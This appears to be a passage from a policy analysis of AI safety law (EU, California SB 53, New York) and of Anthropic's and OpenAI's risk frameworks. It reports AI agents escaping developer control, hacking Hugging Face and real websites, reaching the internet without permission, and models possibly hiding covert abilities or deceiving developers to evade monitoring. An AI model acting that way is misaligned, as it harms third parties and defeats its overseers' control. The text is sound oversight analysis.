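Lawyers and journalists have questioned how far the EU's reporting duty extends. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report this incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the rules may not cover the model OpenAI blamed. The act applies mainly to models placed on the European market, and an experimental model may never reach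 it. A company's most serious accident could therefore involve a model that the reporting duty does not clearly cover.

### California's duty to publish and comply

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law of its kind and notes that Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, which according to BillTrack50's summary are those with annual revenue above $500 million.

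According to the official summary on CalMatters, a large developer must write a framework, publish it on its website and put it into practice. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must also comply with its framework, a duty the Seoul commitments did not impose.

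SB 53 gives California less say over the content of a company's framework than the EU has under its code. A developer must explain how it takes account of national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but it doesn't have to reach the forefront of safety practice or use measurable tiers. It must also describe how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to release a model. SB 53 sets no limit on the residual risk a developer may accept and doesn't give the state power to block a release.

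Under SB 53, a developer must review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Google gave reasons when it dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025, but it could have said nothing. SB 53 would require a developer to disclose such a change. The law still lets a developer weaken a promise it expects to break, as long as it does so before breaking it.

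### What counts as a catastrophe

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) requires frameworks to address "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The California State Assembly's bill analysis confirms that the harm must come from a single incident. Thirty deaths and 25 serious injuries in one attack would meet the threshold, but ten separate attacks that each killed ten people would not.

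The incident must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

This definition specifies how severe the harm must be, but not how likely. One developer could put the yearly chance of such an incident at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, and both could conclude that their risk was "material", or both that it wasn't. HSE's workplace limits, by contrast, specify how likely a death is allowed to be.

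The law also addresses marginal risk. Its definition excludes the risk from information that people could already get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, such as a library book. Google DeepMind can still consider rivals' models when it decides whether to accept residual risk, but it can't use their answers to take a danger outside the law's definition.

### Incidents and whistleblowers

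Developers have to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights, and a person is hurt or killed as a result;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
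- a developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed as a result;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Three of these require actual harm, and the fourth excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. According to GovAI, California officials said that the Hugging Face hack did not reach the reporting threshold. Hundreds of agents had attacked another company for about two and a half days, but nobody was hurt and nobody put the damage near $1 billion. Scott Wiener, the law's author, called the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI itself had asked the state in August 2026 to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

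A reporting rule that waits for injuries is a poor way to find out whether safeguards work. Aviation regulators study near misses to find weaknesses before people die. California's rule leaves out most near misses, which would be the best evidence of whether a company underestimated the risk its safeguards leave.

The whistleblower rules could make up for some of this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that they protect people who tell regulators or their employer about dangers from catastrophic risk, or about violations of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

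Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protections. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It would probably not cover an engineer on a product team who notices that colleagues have skipped a promised test. That engineer may still be protected by California's general law for employees who report illegal conduct, because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. Employees can recognise a breach more easily when the framework's promises are precise.

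### Penalties and New York's version

California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its framework, or that makes a materially misleading statement about its risks. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and far less for the leading developers. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030.

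New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, went further than California's law on acceptable risk. It would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court would have had to decide what counted as unreasonable, but the law, rather than the company, would have set the standard.

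Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended version dropped that prohibition and copied much of California's approach. It keeps a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher penalties for repeat violations, and it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

| | EU act and code | California | New York |
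|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Company's own framework | One way to show compliance | Must publish and follow | Must publish and follow |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
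| Who sets the limit on risk | Company, with review by the Commission | Company | Company |

### The incentive to promise vaguely

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise little. A company that writes "we will test every new model for four dangers and publish the results" can be caught leaving one out. If it writes "we may consider testing where appropriate", a prosecutor would struggle to prove it had done anything wrong. A company that makes the specific promise therefore takes on more legal risk, even if it behaves better.

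OpenAI has been publicly accused of violating SB 53. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, the company committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories. The Midas Project, the watchdog that spotted Anthropic's deletion of its White House commitments, then found no such tiers for three releases, including GPT-6 Astra. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are", but that a company then has to follow them (Beatrice Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

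OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices match legal requirements. The Midas Project objects that the older framework includes no assessment for loss of control. No court has ruled on the accusation. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if each release counted as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier counted separately.

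OpenAI would have been safer from this accusation if it had never mentioned tiers. A company could also try to limit its liability by putting modest promises in the document it writes for regulators and more ambitious ones elsewhere. That might not work in California, because SB 53 defines a framework as the protocols a company uses to manage catastrophic risk, whatever the document is called. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies wherever a company makes them.

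*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends this kind of law on the grounds that AI changes too quickly for legislators to fix detailed rules now, and that companies have much of the expertise needed to write them. It recommends that governments let companies design their own practices, require them to disclose the evidence, and check their claims. On this view, even a mediocre framework is useful, because it shows officials what to ask for in the next law. The report accepts that California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and needs to get better at evaluating models.

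Under SB 53, officials receive summaries and incident reports, but they have no right to test a model or inspect a company's safety records. If they can't verify a vague promise, people learn little from its publication.

A government can counter the incentive by requiring some precision. OpenAI's four categories are the four dangers the EU code requires signatories to assess, and one of them, harmful manipulation, is not in California's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI therefore probably wrote its tiers with the EU code in mind. If so, the EU's demand for measurable tiers led OpenAI to make a promise specific enough for a watchdog in California to test.

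The frameworks that companies rewrote in 2026 are mixed evidence. After SB 53 took effect, Meta removed its explicit promise to stop developing a model with critical risk, as a cautious lawyer might advise. But in the same revision it named its decision-makers and gave example refusal rates.

SB 53 may have had little to do with the weaker promises to pause that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noticed. Some of the companies made a pause depend on what competitors do, which suggests they feared falling behind more than they feared a $1 million penalty. SaferAI had also found plenty of vague wording in frameworks published before the law applied. The law probably adds to companies' existing preference for flexibility, but nobody has separated its effect from that of competition.

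### Suits under older laws

California has used laws broader than SB 53 against OpenAI. The state served the company with a subpoena at the end of September, which it announced in the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued on 16 November 2026. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law but not SB 53, so a ruling might leave open whether OpenAI broke the newer act.

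The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, the company answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. The case is at an early stage.

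OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. This reply compares OpenAI with its competitors, but the state's nuisance claim concerns the danger that OpenAI's own testing posed to outsiders, which is closer to absolute risk. The claim would remain even if other developers had tested their models just as badly.

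The suit also makes vague promises legally riskier for companies than they seem under SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public with general assurances about robust monitoring and secure testing. If a court agrees, a company could be liable for describing its safeguards reassuringly, even if it never promised a particular test or threshold. A nuisance claim doesn't depend on what a company promised.

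Four days earlier, four non-profits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the SpaceX companies behind xAI's models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the developers have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they don't fully understand. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but private groups can sometimes sue under the older Unfair Competition Law. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the non-profits want the court to halt further development. That is far more than California could order under SB 53.

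## How Anthropic weighs the risk its safeguards leave

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and is one of the companies the non-profits are suing, adopted its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It gave up that promise in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes long reports on the risk that remains after its safeguards, and it may consider what other companies are doing when it decides whether to go ahead.

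### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The first version of the policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The policy defined the second and third levels in detail but left the higher ones largely blank.

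Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build stronger safeguards than it otherwise would have. To meet the third level, which mainly concerns chemical and biological weapons, the company developed classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It switched these safeguards on in May 2025.

Anthropic also loosened some rules. Anthropic (2026) records in its version history that it once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of the policy, in October 2024, allowed six months. In May 2025, the same month it switched on the third-level safeguards, it decided that they need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that rushing tests made them worse, and that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users rather than from theft. Both reasons may be sound,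 but each time Anthropic was changing a rule that it had to follow itself.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite.

Anthropic explained that it had expected clearer tests and more help from governments. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. More powerful models were available by the time laboratory trials finished. American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards needed at higher levels.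 RAND had described security against top-priority attacks by the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's main argument, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, is that if one developer paused to make its models safer while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

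The case for dropping the promise to pause depends almost entirely on the argument that pausing while competitors continue would make the world less safe. Ambiguous tests are a reason to leave a wider safety margin, not to drop the promise, and Anthropic had already been widening the margin by adding safeguards when it was unsure. If a necessary safeguard is impossible, the promise matters more, because it was meant for that situation.

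In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in his AI newsletter, Mowshowitz also objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. For example, a researcher who had joined Anthropic because it promised to pause could not undo that choice. In Anthropic's defence, it considered keeping the promise in name by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but decided instead to say openly what it would no longer promise.

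### What Anthropic promises and what it recommends

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for every leading developer. It says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current safeguards | Argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
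| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Apply safeguards at least as strong as the current ones to more uses | Protect against well-funded teams too, probably with security near the fourth of RAND's five levels |
| Sabotage its developer's work in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on its models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Argue strongly that this will not happen |
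| Automate or dramatically speed up research | Improve security, monitoring and testing, and publish reports with external review | Protect against the strongest states and against the company's own staff, including its chief executive |

The gap is clearest for new weapons. Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security good enough to resist well-funded attackers, but it promises only that its own safeguards will be at least as strong as those it built against people with modest resources. It could therefore keep every promise and still fall short of what it believes safety requires. Anthropic says it will describe such gaps in its risk reports, which would let readers see how large they are.

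Anthropic also thinks that third parties should eventually decide which developers' safety arguments are good enough. Until that happens, Anthropic judges its own arguments.

### A risk report step by step

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a chosen date, and any internal model that Anthropic has judged to pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It covers models up to 15 July, including Model 2, an internal model more capable than the company's best public one.

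Anthropic first lists the threats it has considered, which in August were misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers would reject), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. For misalignment, it looked at eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model planting hidden weaknesses in code or copying itself out of the company's control. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that cyberattacks were not among the main threats. He also objected that ruling out eight imagined routes does little to rule out others. In the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI's agents did much of their damage incidentally, and a list of deliberate plots doesn't cover that kind of harm well.

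Anthropic next considers evidence about what the models can do and how they behave. The first claim about misalignment in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". In tests, they were poor at planning without writing down their reasoning and at hiding what they did. However, a model with strong covert abilities might notice that it was being tested and hide them. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, and Mowshowitz points out that many of the report's later claims depend on this first one.

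Anthropic then describes its safeguards and how well they work. It guards against misalignment with automated monitoring of what models do inside the company, reviews of the code they write, and closed environments that limit what the models can access.

The fourth step is to assess the absolute risk that remains. Anthropic divides misalignment risk into problems it knows about, hidden problems that would appear across many situations, and hidden problems that would appear only in particular ones. For each, it considers the chance that the problem exists, the harm it would cause, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. In principle it multiplies these, but in practice it mostly describes them with words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

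Small errors can compound in this kind of calculation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance of a hidden problem, a 5% chance that it would lead to an attempted catastrophe, and a 20% chance that the safeguards would miss the attempt. The risk is then 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. If each estimate should have been three times as high, the risk is 0.54%, or about 1 in 185. An error of that size in any one estimate would not be surprising, because the field has so little data.

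In August, Anthropic raised its overall misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Its individual claims still pointed to a very low risk, but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. That is sensible, but without numbers an outsider can't tell how much riskier "low" is than "very low".

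Finally, Anthropic explains whether the benefits justify the risks. This risk acceptance criterion is much looser than the old one. Unlike HSE, Anthropic sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough benefit could justify any risk. A company will also rarely conclude that the world would be better off without its products. Anthropic counts its own position as a leading developer among the benefits, and devoted a section of the August report to it.

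The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and any resulting plans. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Normally neither the board nor the trust has to approve the decision.

### Safeguards that were not working

A company can't accurately estimate the remaining risk unless it knows how well its safeguards are working. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had not been running on conversations with its contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with those safeguards, until April 2026. Anthropic published its first risk report during that period, in February 2026.

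Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and there is no sign that any of them tried to build a weapon. But the residual risk was higher for eleven months than anyone would have calculated by assuming that the classifiers covered everyone.

Mowshowitz raises a similar problem with the company's monitoring. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This weakens the argument that Anthropic would probably notice if a model started behaving dangerously.

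Mowshowitz still thought better of the company after reading the report, because it had voluntarily disclosed alarming things. Such disclosure is a reason to value these reports even where their conclusions are weak. Outsiders could not have made either criticism without the August report.

### When Anthropic can point to its competitors

Like Google DeepMind and OpenAI, Anthropic can consider what competitors do when making its decisions. It must assess the absolute risk from its own models and admit when that risk is significant, but it may then argue that the risk matters less because other developers' models pose risks anyway.

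If Anthropic concludes that the industry as a whole poses a high risk, and uses that conclusion as part of its case for going ahead, its report must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what good will come of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. This is a check on management, which in other cases decides and informs them afterwards. However, the policy doesn't define "major role", and management writes the analysis that would show whether the argument played one. In August Anthropic rated the most serious risks low, so it had little need for the argument.

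In an appendix, Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on competitors. A "highly capable" model in these commitments is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
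- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will match their overall level of protection and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these commitments requires a delay in what may be the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. One careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from the second commitment. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but its old policy would have required a pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

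### Testing the argument with numbers

How much difference one company's restraint makes depends on how the harm would happen. Using invented numbers again, suppose that five companies offer equally capable models, that criminals use all five equally, and that the chance of a resulting catastrophe is 1% a year. One company then blocks every criminal who tries to use its model. If all the blocked criminals switch to the other models, the risk stays at 1%. If half of them give up, it falls to 0.9%. The marginal-risk argument works well here, because an unprotected rival almost cancels the benefit of the safeguards.

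Now suppose the danger is an accident inside a company, such as losing control of a model, and each of the five companies has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this way each year. The chance that none of them does is 0.99 to the fifth power, or 95.1%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9%. If one company stops, the total falls to 3.9%, a drop of about one percentage point, or a fifth of the total. The presence of a careless rival doesn't by itself cancel that benefit.

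Anthropic could reply that if it paused, its rivals might rush to win its customers or feel less pressure to match its safeguards. To cancel the pause's benefit in this example, the risk from each of the other four companies would have to rise from 1% to 1.25%. That is possible, but rivals might also slow down once a leading competitor had stopped pressing them. Anthropic would need evidence about how they would react, and its policy contains none.

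The argument becomes more dangerous when every company uses it. Suppose each of five companies could cut its own accident risk from 1% to 0.1%. If each declines because the other four would still leave a risk of 3.9%, the total risk stays at 4.9% instead of falling to 0.5%.

One company's safeguards against misuse achieve nothing if criminals can switch to another company's model. Each company can therefore be right that its own safeguards make no difference, even though the risk would fall by 90% if all five had safeguards that stopped 90% of criminals whichever model they tried.

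| Invented example: yearly risk of catastrophe | No company acts | One company cuts its risk by 90% | All five do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, where blocked criminals switch models | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Independent accidents | 4.9% | 4.0% | 0.5% |

The marginal-risk argument therefore supports rules that bind every company more than it supports accepting a high risk. Anthropic partly agrees, since it wants industry-wide oversight and has to report what it did to encourage regulation. But trying to persuade governments doesn't reduce the risk if the attempt fails.

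The argument is also weakest for two of Anthropic's three main threats, misaligned models and runaway AI research, because they are closer to the accident case than to the misuse case. Google DeepMind doesn't consider competitors when deciding whether to deploy models with these dangers, but Anthropic's policy has no such restriction.

### External review and redactions

Anthropic removes some material from the public version of each report, for example to protect trade secrets or to avoid helping attackers. Since a revision in July 2026, it has had to disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason. The revision also narrowed access inside the company, where all staff with regular clearance could previously read the unredacted report. Anthropic now has to show it to only 200 employees.

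The policy requires a full external review only if the report covers a highly capable model and the redactions would prevent an outside reader from judging its conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review, though Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report. In a full review, the reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The trust must approve the reviewer, which cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic.

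METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments before the policy called for it. Its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered an assessment in which Anthropic had described the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible". In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and thought that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

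METR (2026) was much more critical of the February risk report's section on automated research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion there. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, but the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research by METR had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before it could do all of it.

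For the August report, METR published separate reviews of two sections. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions, but readers can't know whether Anthropic would have allowed a much harsher review to be published. Under the policy's full process, reviewers can publish anything except confidential information.

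### Whether AI had doubled the pace of research

METR's second review concerned the most important threshold in the policy, the one for automated AI research. Anthropic counts this threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts the threshold as met if it were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and in a way that seems likely to speed up progress further.

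Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If companies previously increased the effective scale of their models ninefold in a year, they would have to increase it 81-fold in the same time. This is much harder than doubling each researcher's productivity, because research also depends on computing power and other things that researchers can't speed up.

Anthropic has revised this definition more than once. On 8 July 2026, a week before the date the August report covers, it specified that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic argued that the threshold should identify a self-reinforcing process, and that steady progress was not a sign of one. Mowshowitz, who is suspicious of such changes in general, expects AI companies to alter a threshold whenever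 a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act if a model is obviously dangerous without technically crossing a threshold.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from data in the private version that one leading indicator implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

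The public statement left out how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold, though it wasn't false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning.

METR based this partly on a larger investigation with unusually good access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work lasted eleven weeks and took the equivalent of two or three full-time METR employees. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on computing power, test scores and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data. According to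 Brinsa, METR did not request or receive access to test the unreleased models itself.

METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many tests (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

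A threshold of two is hard to apply to estimates this uncertain, so the rewrite kept the ambiguity that Anthropic had complained about when it gave up its earlier thresholds. METR's warning in its review of the February report also looks justified, since research seems to have sped up considerably while Anthropic still needed its researchers.

The public can't fully check METR's reasoning. METR explained in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could accelerate other AI developers. That is a respectable reason if faster progress is the danger, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. METR could at least disclose that the redactions existed and how much they mattered.

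In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but suggested that Congress should ask for the full version. He also quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had compared the assessment with Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had already been crossed.

METR published its review of the section on automated research, along with the larger investigation, on 5 November, almost four months after the date the August report covered. At the speed METR estimated, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about seven months.

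### What happened after Anthropic crossed the threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Because the policy uses the word "expect", Anthropic could acknowledge the threshold without settling the dispute about the July data.

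Under the original policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for the next level. Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold would require a delay only if one of two commitments about competitors applied, and neither fits the situation well. Anthropic is unlikely to have clear evidence that neither OpenAI nor Google will soon follow. It would also struggle to argue that every rival has contained the risk when California is suing OpenAI over repeated losses of control.

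Anthropic has a list of safeguards it plans for this threshold. Most of them are also in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic describes as public goals that it may change. On 19 October, three weeks before the filing, Anthropic reported mixed progress.

| Planned measure | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ambitious security projects | Broadly achieved, according to Anthropic, though it put off matching physical security for its isolated computing environments |
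| Central records of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for threats | Due by 1 January 2027 |
| Systematic checks of models' alignment | In use, but Anthropic retired the related goal and stopped routinely checking samples of training data, which had revealed nothing new |
| Internal red-teaming better than its public bounty programme | Completed early; an automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons |

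The red-teaming result is the most impressive because Anthropic set a test in advance and its system passed. The system also needed only a day or two, while the human contestants had weeks or months. The missing records are the most worrying gap. If AI does much of the research, the company most needs a reliable way to see what its models are doing, and Anthropic has already failed to notice models reaching the internet.

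Automation also reached the threshold sooner than Anthropic had planned for. In the roadmap, Anthropic had called this level of automation plausible "as soon as early 2027" and expected to have met most of its goals by then. It had also given itself until 15 January 2027 to publish proposals for how governments could control the pace of AI development, or explain why it would not.

The next risk report is due by mid-February 2027. If it covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, Anthropic must, for the first time, arrange the full external review. But Anthropic based its November statement on future models, so it could argue that none of its current models is highly capable and that the requirement doesn't yet apply. The trust could settle the matter by requesting a review anyway.

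## How OpenAI decides whether remaining risk is acceptable

OpenAI uses two documents to decide whether a model is safe enough. The Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, is its own system for managing the most severe dangers. OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the EU and Californian rules. Under both, OpenAI will release a dangerous model only if safeguards make the remaining risk low enough, but neither gives a figure for how low the risk must be.

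### High and Critical models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
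| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

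OpenAI measures how much a model helps novice weapon-makers compared with the tools people had in 2021, so a dangerous ability doesn't look ordinary just because a competitor's newer model also has it.

OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement is much higher than Anthropic's. Anthropic's can be met when AI progress doubles in speed, while OpenAI's example requires progress five times as fast as in 2024.

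A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and security controls while OpenAI develops it. A Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards. It promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

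### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, with the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. For each test, OpenAI chooses a score in advance, called an "indicative threshold". A model that reaches this score may have crossed a capability threshold.

The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. It doesn't have to follow the scores, because OpenAI wants a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

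If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could cause severe harm, either through misuse or by acting against its developers' wishes. For each one, they describe the safeguards and how well these work. They then assess the risk that remains.

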